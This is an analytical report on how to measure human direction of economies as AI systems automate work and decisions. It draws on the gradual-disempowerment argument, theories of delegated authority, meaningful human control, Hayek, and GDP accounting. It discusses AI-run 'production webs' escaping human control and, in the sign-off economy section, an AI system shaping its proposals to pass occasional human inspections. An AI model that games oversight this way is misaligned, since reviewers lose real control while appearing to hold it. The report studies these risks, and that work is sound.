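# Measuring how much human agency remains in increasingly automated economies

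## What it means for people to direct an economy

Human agency in an economy is the capacity of people, individually or together, to set economic goals and to change economic outcomes by their decisions. Economic statistics do not measure it directly, and until recently there was little need for them to. People ran the firms, did most of the work that needed judgement and bought most of what the firms sold, so output and wages also roughly measured human activity. AI systems that can plan, buy and invest weaken that connection. An economy could grow quickly, employ most adults and pay them well while software decided most of what it produced and how.

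Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive as pay for their work. An indicator is something observable used in place of something harder to observe, as the labour share often is for the economic position of workers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as buying, trading or writing and running code, with little step-by-step instruction. Agency of this kind comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that make it up, including representing the environment, planning, learning and acting without outside control. They argue that even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a modest degree of agency.

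A country could have rising GDP and a steady labour share, which are normally considered good news, even if its people decided very little. Saying what such a country has lost, if anything, requires an account of how economies come to serve people.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures today broadly produce what people want, and they call this fit "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often apply to single AI systems. They claim only that the fit exists and that nothing guarantees it, not that it is complete or just.

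Two mechanisms keep an economy under human direction. People direct it explicitly when they boycott companies, go on strike, buy products that match their values, seek work in industries they prefer, and vote. The implicit mechanism, to which Kulveit and colleagues give more weight, is that firms need workers and customers, who are largely the same people. Somebody who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom act out of self-interest, and can pay for it because he or she does useful work for somebody else. The coffee trade can therefore serve people without anyone intending it to. Kulveit and colleagues cite two US figures as signs of this arrangement, consumer spending of around 70% of GDP and a labour share that has stayed near 60% for over a century.

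Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply than people, they may have no other work to move on to, and by default most income will no longer go to workers. Both mechanisms would then weaken. A strike would cost an employer little if it didn't need the strikers, and companies could easily withstand a boycott by people with small incomes.

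The argument has two further premises. Markets already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the others. Redistribution is the paper's best example. A government that taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income restores household finances, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Keeping the economy aligned then falls to the state, which faces pressures of its own. If people keep losing influence in all three domains, the paper concludes, they end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to sustain themselves.

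All of this can happen without anyone wanting it. Firms that let AI systems decide can act faster than rivals that insist on human review. AI labour can be copied for the cost of computing power, whereas human expertise takes years to train. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions that few governments apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in learning it, which speeds up the takeover. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which company directors go against the advice of their AI systems and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The directors still have the right to steer the company, but using it has become too expensive.

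Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, perhaps through shareholdings or a universal basic income, but their influence shrinks relative to that of AI systems. Growth is strong, life may be comfortable, and the apparent prosperity can hide the shift in power. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by standard measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that people need to survive might decay because other customers pay more. The paper compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

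The evidence behind these steps is uneven. The 70% and 60% figures are solid, but they show only that people work and consume, not that economies serve people because they depend on them. The closest test comes from politics, where governments funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, tend to be less answerable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. No such comparison exists for the economy itself, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen the implicit mechanism absent. The conditional step also requires that AI replace human work on balance and that income from capital be a poor substitute for wages as a source of influence. For the second requirement, the paper cites one suggestive case, the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

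80,000 Hours lists different objections: that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent management. Under the second objection, people would lose influence, but this would not necessarily be bad. No indicator can settle whether the loss would be bad, but indicators might show whether it is happening. Kulveit and colleagues call for new ones: the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They also list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that extends human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence, which has to be answered before measuring begins.

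### Participation, benefit and direction

This report distinguishes between participation, benefit and direction, which usually occur together. *Participation* means that people do the work or make the purchases, whether or not they decide anything of consequence. *Benefit* is the income, goods, services and leisure that people get from the economy. *Direction* means that people's choices affect what is produced, for whom and how.

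People can benefit from an economy, participate in it or direct it without doing all three. A small child benefits without working or directing much. A forced labourer participates, with little benefit and no direction. A retired founder who uses her majority stake to close a factory directs a good deal without working. Most adults do some of each, which is why one statistic has so often served as a measure of all three.

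People direct an outcome to the extent that a different choice on their part would have produced a different outcome of the kind they were choosing. A clerk who mistypes an order and sends ten thousand chairs to the wrong city has changed an economic outcome, but he hasn't directed it, because he didn't choose that city. Direction also has levels, since choosing whether the country builds another reactor directs many later choices, while choosing dinner directs only dinner. And it can be very unequal. If one person settled everything, that person would direct the economy, but people in general would not. This is why formal theories of power are used to identify decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter.

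In these terms, the implicit mechanism in the gradual disempowerment argument runs from participation to benefit. Firms serve people because they need their participation, and this can work even where nobody directs much. The explicit mechanism is direction itself. In relative disempowerment, people still benefit from the economy but gradually lose the ability to direct it. In absolute disempowerment, they lose both the benefit and the direction. Statistics on living standards can detect absolute disempowerment but can miss relative disempowerment altogether.

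### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to make a decision without actually making it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built the standard economic model of this gap between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that the board may be under the sway of top executives, and that the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

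In the model a principal (a board, say) and an agent (a manager) can carry out one project or none. The principal learns what every candidate project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the probability by spending more effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal. He then gets the project he likes best, and she gets *αB* on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well his interests match hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing, because some of the projects are bad enough to make a blind choice unwise. Her expected payoff is therefore

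*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself.

The expression (1 − *E*)*e* inside the middle term is the probability that the agent's choice prevails even though the principal holds every formal right. Suppose a manager studies one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1) and an AI system is well informed nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The manager's own judgement then settles 10% of cases, the system's settles 81%, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%, although an organisation chart would show the manager in charge of every case.

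In this model, an uninformed principal does best by rubber-stamping proposals, since overruling a better-informed agent risks picking something worse. According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority shifts to subordinates when a superior oversees too many matters, decisions are urgent, several superiors must agree before anyone can intervene, or a superior has a reputation for leaving small things alone. AI agents produce more proposals and produce them faster, which worsens at least the overload and the urgency.

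*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI advice. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision. Park adds a layer that the 1997 model lacks, called "stacked delegation". The company that built the system has already shaped which recommendations it will give, and the customer cannot change that. In scenario tests comparing a version of Meta's Llama model from before alignment training with one from after it, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it good reason to. The tests used constructed scenarios, not observations of working firms, so they give little evidence of how often this constraint matters in practice. They do show that some of the real authority a manager gives up may go to the vendor as well as the software,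 even though the vendor never sees the decision.

### Delegation and meaningful human control

People can transfer real authority without losing agency, as they do when they hire a competent accountant. *Delegation* is handing a decision to another person or system while keeping the right to set its terms and withdraw it. (Aghion and Tirole use the word more narrowly, for a transfer that the principal cannot overrule.) Delegation gradually becomes loss of control when people formally keep the right to set terms and withdraw but can no longer use it, because they cannot tell whether the terms are being met or because they have lost reversal capacity, the practical ability to take the decision back.

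The most careful attempt to draw that line comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). For some years, diplomats accepted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

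The *tracking* condition is that a decision-making system be responsive "to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or machinery stand between a person and the final effect. To be responsive, the system must behave properly in the case at hand, and it must also be true that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, until researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. An investment system could likewise follow human wishes by accident, for as long as the most profitable choices happened to be the ones people wanted.

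The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition fails when these two kinds of understanding are split between people. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine. Nobody is then in control, even though everyone has behaved more or less reasonably.

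For economies, this means that a person can be part of a process without controlling it. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls nothing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes the same point about people who must supervise systems that run at a speed and scale far beyond them. People can also control a system without intervening constantly, and from a distance in time and place. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking, which concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons, with classical engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. Control does not guarantee that people will act decently, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

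The account can be applied to an economy, but less easily than to a weapon, because a market has millions of intersecting chains of command instead of one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open *whose* reasons a system should track, so long as they are human. For a missile, law and military rank narrow the answer. In an economy, ten shareholders and ten million customers may want opposite things, and a firm that tracked only the shareholders' reasons would still meet the condition as written.

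### Four economies with the same growth rate

Suppose that four countries each report GDP growth of 5% a year for thirty years.

In the *rentier economy*, people own the companies, live on the dividends, and spend as they please. AI managers decide everything else, including investment, suppliers, product lines, and prices.

In the *sign-off economy*, nearly every adult has a job approving what AI systems propose, without checking it. Every contract, loan and purchase order carries a human name.

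In the *veto economy*, AI systems do almost all the work. People decide what the work is for, through firms, public bodies and elections. They can stop any project, and occasionally do.

In the *closed-loop economy*, AI-run firms buy most of what other AI-run firms produce, mainly computing equipment, energy and factories, and use it to expand.

| Economy | Participation | Benefit | Formal authority of people | Real authority of people |
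|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentier | As buyers only | High | Complete, as owners | Over household purchases, and little else |
| Sign-off | High, in work and in buying | High | Complete, down to single decisions | Very little at work; some as buyers |
| Veto | As buyers; little paid work | Depends on the goals they set | Complete | High |
| Closed-loop | Low and falling | A shrinking share of output | Uncertain | Almost none |

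Because of how national accountants record purchases, GDP growth cannot distinguish these countries. The labour share can, but it is a poor proxy for how much people direct the economy. It is highest in the sign-off economy, where human decisions matter least at work, and close to zero in the veto economy, where they matter most.

The sign-off economy is the Aghion and Tirole model with *E* close to zero. Its people may be content, and if the systems' aims match theirs, they may be right not to check. But it fails the tracing condition because, although someone can always be held legally responsible for a decision, that person never understood it. Reviewers might still have influence without ever refusing anything, if an AI system predicted occasional serious inspections and shaped its proposals to pass them. Whether a sign-off changes outcomes is therefore a question of fact about each workplace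 that counting signatures cannot answer.

In the veto economy, people can delegate work to machines and still direct the economy. This is close to what Liu and Xu mean by human agency, which is the power to define a system's goals and the final authority to reject or alter what it produces on important matters. It also resembles today's division of labour with AI agents, in which people still specify most of the end goals and, as Chai and Railton observe, the systems work out sub-goals and plans. But the veto works only if somebody notices a bad project in time, understands it well enough to object, and has a tolerable alternative. Otherwise, the veto economy becomes a sign-off economy with fewer jobs. People also need real power to set goals, because with only a veto they would be choosing among the futures that machines put before them.

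Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier description of the closed-loop economy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who call it a "production web". Companies automate in order to act quickly, then prefer to trade with other automated companies, until no link in the chain depends on a human worker or customer. The early decades could feel mild. If household consumption starts at 70% of GDP and grows by 1% a year while GDP grows by 5%, then after thirty years people consume about a third more than they did, but their share of output has fallen to about 22%. This is relative disempowerment, which becomes absolute if the AI-run firms' demand for land and energy makes food and housing unaffordable. In an uncomfortable variant, one founder ordered the expansion, still wants it and could halt it. The firms would then track that person's reasons, and the system might count as under meaningful human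 control even though only one human controlled it.

The last of the four, the rentier economy, is the hardest to judge. Its people choose what they consume, and if the AI managers respond to sales, those choices influence much of production. If people start eating lentils instead of beef, farms will grow more lentils. But no person decides how to grow the lentils, whether to build a port, or how much of the country's income to invest rather than consume. The owners have the legal right to replace their AI managers, but they would be replacing one system they do not understand with another. Whether they direct their economy depends on how much control consumer choice gives them, which economists were arguing about long before AI.

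### Hayek's objection

Friedrich Hayek would have questioned the premise that people direct an economy. He thought that nobody is in charge of a market economy, and that this is the point of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty steamer or an estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity. Prices let them coordinate without pooling what they know. If tin becomes scarce, because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, the price rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less tin, switch to substitutes or reopen old sources, and hardly any of them know why it became scarce. Hayek had little patience with critics who wanted "conscious direction" instead. He saw the task as extending the use of resources beyond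 what any one mind could control.

Hayek later took this point further in his 1968 essay *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (online at IEA, 2016), where he complained that the word "economy" covers two different things. A household or a firm arranges its means to serve a ranked set of ends. A market is a network of many such economies, which he proposed calling a *catallaxy*, and it has no ranked set of ends of its own. Since nobody knows all the ends that people pursue through a market, Hayek thought it meaningless to judge one by how far it achieves them. This is a serious objection to measuring human direction of an economy. If the market order never had a director, AI cannot have taken the director's place, and a falling index of "human control of the economy" might be tracking something that never existed.

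The objection is right that people have never come close to fully directing a whole economy, so any measure that treats 1990 or 1950 as a time when people were in control has a false baseline. But direction as defined above requires only that people's choices make a difference, not that anyone directs the whole. Hayek's own market is full of such choices, and he described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons". In the tin story, nobody chose the total, but tens of thousands of decisions produced it, each made by somebody with a purpose and some local knowledge.

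If AI purchasing agents replaced the tin users, the price system would still send tin where buyers will pay most for it. Hayek's efficiency argument doesn't depend on whether the "man on the spot" is human, and if a machine knows more, the argument even favours leaving the decision to the machine. But Hayek also singled out the freedom of individuals to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge and skill as a feature of the market order worth preserving. A fully automated tin market would lose that freedom even though it still coordinated the use of tin.

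Hayek's other writings leave more room for collective choice than the objection suggests. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted by Liberty Fund, 1981), he compares a spontaneous order to a crystal. No one can place the molecules, but a chemist can create the conditions in which the crystal forms. People can likewise use legal rules to shape a market's general character, though not its details. Human direction can therefore enter an undirected market in at least two places, the single transaction and the rules. Hayek also wrote that the chief regularity in people's conduct that gives a market society its order is that "they all work to earn an income". He took that regularity for granted, whereas Kulveit and colleagues, in their argument about gradual disempowerment, expect AI to remove it.

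Hayek's teacher Ludwig von Mises makes the strongest claim for dispersed steering. In *Human Action*, he puts entrepreneurs at the helm of the ship, but writes that "The captain is the consumer". Market prices convey consumers' orders, and a business that ignores those orders loses money and fails. If Mises is right, people in the rentier economy direct it about as much as shoppers ever did, even though who runs its businesses has changed.

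Some of the reasons to doubt that consumers direct production come from Mises's own school. Mises admitted, in a passage quoted in a Mises Institute commentary, that monopoly prices infringe the supremacy of consumers. *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, also from the Mises Institute, points out that owners alone decide whether to sell their property and labour or keep them idle, so consumers never commanded production outright. Hayek rejected Joseph Schumpeter's suggestion that consumers, in valuing goods, also value the means of producing them. The value of steel or land depends on supply conditions that shoppers know nothing about. Consumer choice therefore influences *what* an economy makes much more than *how* it makes it. Human managers, engineers and buyers used to decide how goods were made.

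Consumers' power to direct the economy also depends on conditions that Mises could leave unstated in the 1940s. Consumers must have enough money to spend that firms suffer when they lose their business. In the closed-loop economy, households are minor customers, and a firm can disappoint them and still prosper. Consumers must also make their own choices. When an AI agent does the household shopping, or a recommendation system selects the few products a buyer sees, a purchase may reflect the software's choice as much as the buyer's. The rentier economy passes the test of dispersed direction to the extent that its people account for a large share of total demand and make their own choices. Both can change while GDP and dividends keep rising.

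Hayek's point about statistics still holds despite this reply. He argued that knowledge of particular circumstances cannot by its nature enter into statistics, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. A count of "decisions made by people" would do this by counting a choice of screws the same as a choice of power station. Weighting decisions by importance would require an agreed ranking of ends across the whole economy, which Hayek said nobody has. It is more feasible to take one kind of decision, such as bank lending or the siting of data centres, and find out whether the result would have been different if the people involved had wanted something else.

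## Why output can look healthy when human direction is gone

All four countries in the example above correctly reported growth of 5% a year. The rules for compiling GDP cover what buyers bought, what they paid and what kind of buyer they were, but they don't require statisticians to find out who or what decided to buy.

### How accountants build GDP

The usual method adds up spending on final goods and services:

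GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *NX*

*C* is household consumption, which covers food, rent, haircuts and software subscriptions. A purchase enters at its price, whether the buyer thought about it for a month or a subscription renewed automatically. *I* is investment, which covers new housing, the buildings, equipment, software and research that firms expect to use for more than a year, and changes in stocks of unsold goods. A factory enters at its cost, whether a board debated it for two years or an algorithm ordered it overnight. *G* is government spending on goods and services, from teachers' pay to fighter jets, whether or not any legislator read the budget. *NX*, net exports, is exports minus imports. Accountants subtract imports because the other three items include goods produced abroad.

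Statisticians can reach the same GDP total by adding up spending on final goods and services, the value that each industry adds to its inputs, or the incomes that production generates. Having three methods makes the figures difficult to falsify, according to Cato Institute's *GDP Little Big Number*. None of the methods records whether a human made the decisions behind the spending or production.

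GDP leaves out sales of intermediate goods, which firms buy and use up in making something else. Suppose a power company sells electricity for 20 to a computing firm, which sells computing for 50 to a design firm, which sells a finished design to a household for 80. Sales come to 150, but GDP rises by only 80, the price of the final product. The value added at each stage (20, 30 and 30) also sums to 80. If two AI-run firms sold each other services and used them all up, they would therefore add nothing to GDP, however much they traded.

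Equipment is different because it lasts. When the computing firm buys servers that will run for five years, accountants treat the firm as a final buyer and record an investment. A data centre is therefore a final good, just as a loaf of bread is. Machine-run firms that build data centres, power stations and chip factories for one another can raise GDP year after year, even if nothing they make ever reaches a household. At first they do not even need buyers, because unsold output is added to inventories and also counts as investment.

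National accounts count a worker's dinner as final consumption, but the electricity that runs a firm's server only as an input. In this one respect they put people ahead of machines, because satisfying households is treated as a purpose of production and running machines as a means. But equipment that serves no household still counts in full in the year a firm buys it.

### Productivity, profits and share prices

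Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If an economy produces 100 units in 50 hours, its productivity is 2 units per hour. If AI systems take over half the work and output stays the same, productivity doubles to 4, and it would keep rising without limit as the last workers left. Productivity statistics would show the same rise if people had used AI to carry out their own plans more quickly.

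A firm's profits can rise when it replaces employees with cheaper software, even if those employees include the managers who made its decisions. US corporate profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These figures don't show whether people or software made the pricing decisions behind them.

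Share prices reflect the profits investors expect in the future, and they can fall when people exercise direction. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours described earlier, the company's share price falls because its directors overruled their AI advisers. An investor who watched only the price would mistake human direction for bad management.

### Growth without consumers

Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100, of which households consume 70. Over the next ten years, real GDP grows by 10% a year while household consumption stays at 70.

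| Year | GDP | Household consumption | All other spending | Household share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 161 | 70 | 91 | 43% |
| 10 | 259 | 70 | 189 | 27% |

Few countries have ever grown so fast for so long. Yet if the population is constant, the average household buys exactly what it bought at the start. The rest of the economy, here mostly investment, has to grow by about 20% a year to make up the difference. Kulveit and colleagues imagine this ending in an economy that builds vast computing infrastructure and runs calculations that people neither understand nor have any use for.

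It may seem that such growth must stop because nobody is buying the product. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in a model published in 1937 that it need not. In his model, a set of processes turns this year's goods into next year's. Doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its outputs. Let *A* be the table of inputs that the processes need, *B* the table of their outputs, and *x* the list of levels at which the processes run. The economy can grow by a factor *α* each year if

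*xB* ≥ *αxA*,

meaning that this year's output of every good covers what next year's larger round of production will need. Von Neumann proved that a highest such *α* exists, and that there are prices at which the interest rate equals the growth rate and every process in use exactly breaks even. Workers appear in the model only through the necessities they consume, which are inputs like fuel. Owners reinvest everything else.

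Suppose an economy produces only corn, and 100 tonnes of seed plus 10 tonnes of food for farm workers produce a harvest of 132 tonnes. The owners set aside 120 tonnes for seed and 12 for food, and the economy grows by 20% a year. There are more workers each year, but none of them eats more than before. Now suppose machines do the farming and use no corn. The owners can then plant all 132 tonnes instead of using some to feed workers, so growth rises to 32% a year and human consumption falls to zero.

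The model proves that growth without rising living standards is coherent, not that it is likely. It assumes that land and energy are never scarce and that owners reinvest. Economists have begun to study related modern models. In a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, Restrepo analyses an economy where computing systems can do all the relevant work without human input, guidance or effort, and the economic problem is how to allocate a growing stock of computing power.

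The assumption about reinvestment is the weakest point, since owners may see no reason to expand when few people can afford what they make. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, total demand falls to 200 items a day, and machines that could supply 10,000 sit mostly idle.

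In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, the part that does not depend on current income, only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. As a result, GDP falls from 100 to about 52. Baseline consumption would have to double to keep GDP at 100. Imas thinks an actual contraction is unlikely, because automation would probably come more gradually, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would step in. He adds that a growing economy could still leave many people much worse off.

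In his model, GDP can hold up without richer households or government help only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than 50%. He calls this unrealistic unless profitable investment opportunities become far more plentiful. They do in the closed-loop economy, because AI-run firms find it profitable to build for one another. If investment ultimately depends on consumers, the loss of household income causes a slump that is visible in the GDP figures. Otherwise, GDP keeps growing despite that loss.

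### How much of US growth comes from AI investment

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. In the first estimate, business investment was already growing at a rate of 12.7%, with spending on information processing equipment up 37.4% and on software up 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Investment in housing fell by 3.3%.

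Estimates of AI's total contribution differ widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put it at a third of growth. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, put the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1.3 percentage points, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). A week later, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted.

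These findings are compatible. If a firm installs servers worth $10 billion and imports $9 billion of them, investment rises by $10 billion, net exports fall by $9 billion, and US GDP rises by $1 billion. Most of the production happened abroad and counts towards another country's GDP. Quoting only the investment figure therefore greatly overstates AI's contribution to US output. Chinn's comparison tends to understate it, because it omits the construction of data centres and power stations, much of which uses local labour and materials.

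Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, use figures from Stanford's AI Index to put corporate AI investment at $252.3 billion for 2024. For human direction, the larger problem is that this total doesn't show whether people or AI systems made the spending decisions. Human boards could have debated and approved every data centre. Gondauri and Batiashvili treat the total as a broad sign of where capital is going and say explicitly that they have not measured how far firms delegate decisions to AI agents.

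The investment figures may be more useful for showing what AI displaces. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is drawing real resources away from other investment. Spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, businesses in several parts of the country report that they cannot find construction workers, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. This is a small-scale version of the competition for resources that Kulveit and colleagues fear, although so far the competing buyers are people.

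### The household consumption share as an indicator

The household consumption share, the part of GDP that households buy for their own use, would have shown within a few years that something was wrong with the ten-year boom in the table above. It also addresses a complaint in Columbia Business School's *660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* that public discussion of GDP treats growth driven by household consumption the same as growth driven by a race in capital spending. The data already exist, and in the United States they go back to 1929.

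Household spending's share of US GDP gives no cause for alarm at present. According to BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), households spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, which is nominal annualized growth of about 5.9% from the second quarter. Nominal GDP grew at 5.6% on the same early estimate, so the household share rose slightly during an AI investment boom. After inflation, consumer spending grew at 3.8%. Because it makes up roughly 70% of GDP, it contributed more than 2.5 of the 3.4 percentage points of real GDP growth first reported.

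There are two reasons for caution. Baker thinks that gains in stock prices, largely due to AI, are driving the growth in consumption. If so, part of the household share depends on the same boom as the investment, and it comes from people who own stock. The quarterly figures are also noisy. BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) shows that consumption's contribution to growth fell from 2.34 points in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.30 and then 0.95 in the next two quarters. The third quarter of 2026 was strong, which doesn't fit a long decline, but Brown reports that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October.

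A low or falling share can also have causes unrelated to machines. During the Second World War, the US share fell from 69.3% in 1940 to 62.7% in 1941 and below 54% in 1942 (BEA, *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2025). Households lost much of their say over what the country produced to officials in Washington, who told car makers to stop making cars and build tanks and aircraft. The share fell even though human direction of the economy was more deliberate than at almost any other time in American history.

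China is a peacetime example. Its household share has been around 40% or lower for about two decades. Chinese households save heavily, and state banks, local governments and companies have invested enormous sums in housing, railways and factories. Many economists think this has gone too far and that Chinese families should get more of what they produce. Their criticism is about who benefits and which people decide, but people still made the choices, as officials, managers and savers.

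High readings can mislead too. The highest figure in the American series, 81.8%, is from 1932, at the bottom of the Great Depression. Firms had almost stopped investing, so consumption made up more of a much smaller total, but consumers had not gained power over industry. The rentier economy would also score well, and so would the sign-off economy as long as its workers were well paid.

Some of these faults can be fixed. Household spending understates what households receive in countries where the state pays for most health care and schooling, but statisticians already publish a broader measure, actual individual consumption, that includes these services. Comparing a country with its own past, over a decade or so, avoids the false alarm that China's level would cause. If the share falls by 20 points and no war, public building programme or jump in household saving explains it, analysts can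 use input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to check whether the new investment is in housing and consumer industries or in equipment for making more equipment.

Timing is harder to deal with because most investment is supposed to pay off later. A country that builds power stations today may consume far more in twenty years. In VoxEU's *Double counting investment*, the economist Robert Barro proposes a measure of national income that would allow for this. GDP counts a machine when a firm buys it and then counts the income it generates. Barro's measure, permanent income, deducts investment in full, using its long-run level instead of this year's. In a steady state, national income then equals consumption, so a closed loop that never delivered anything to households would add nothing to permanent income in the long run. But to calculate the measure today,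 a statistician must forecast how much of the economy's output will go to investment decades from now, and during a rapid AI build-out that amount is in dispute.

### The "ghost GDP" dispute

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published in an investors' newsletter that February, describes growth without consumers. It grew out of a question posed by the investor Alap Shah and is written as a market memo from June 2028, presented as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI agents replace white-collar workers, who then spend less. Companies that sell to them protect their margins by buying more AI, which eliminates more jobs. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 38% from its peak.

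The term "Ghost GDP" comes from the early part of the essay's scenario, when output is still booming. It means output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". The essay's example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys no consumer goods. The meaning changed slightly when journalists explained the term after the essay unsettled the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, gave a narrower and much better definition, describing it as output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates through the *human consumer* economy.

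As originally worded, the claim conflicts with how accountants define output. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, makes this its main reply. If GDP rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have risen, so measured output cannot surge while total demand collapses. Profits don't disappear either, because their owners spend or reinvest them and governments tax them.

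In the essay's example, a typical company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. If its sales stay the same, wages fall by $30 million, the company's profit rises by $15 million, and the AI supplier takes in another $15 million. Total income is unchanged, but $30 million of it has moved from employees to shareholders and the AI industry, and what happens next depends on what they do with it.

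In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that a flood of new goods and billions in income for AI owners can exist together only if prices fall far enough for most people to buy a lot. He asked where the AI companies' revenue would otherwise come from.

In a closed-loop economy, AI companies would sell mainly to each other. Cowen's question is a good reply to scenarios in which they sell mainly to the public, as most of the companies in Citrini's story do. It is weaker against a closed loop, and he offers no separate argument against one. Citadel's identity does not rule out a closed loop either, because investment is one of the things that can rise. Both replies are strong arguments against the idea of a slump that GDP fails to register, but they do not address growth that GDP registers correctly and that does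 little for households.

Citadel also gives a practical reason to doubt that events would move as fast as in the essay. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms now use, and the extra demand would raise its price. Firms will keep a person wherever computing costs more for the same task. This limit could weaken as chips get cheaper, but it makes a two-year collapse hard to believe.

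Lichtenberg reports that some of the essay's more sympathetic readers raised a milder historical version of the scenario. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per head rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". The output went largely to profits and new investment, and mill owners made the decisions. A long stretch of growth can therefore bring little gain to most households even when humans fully direct the economy, though very unequally.

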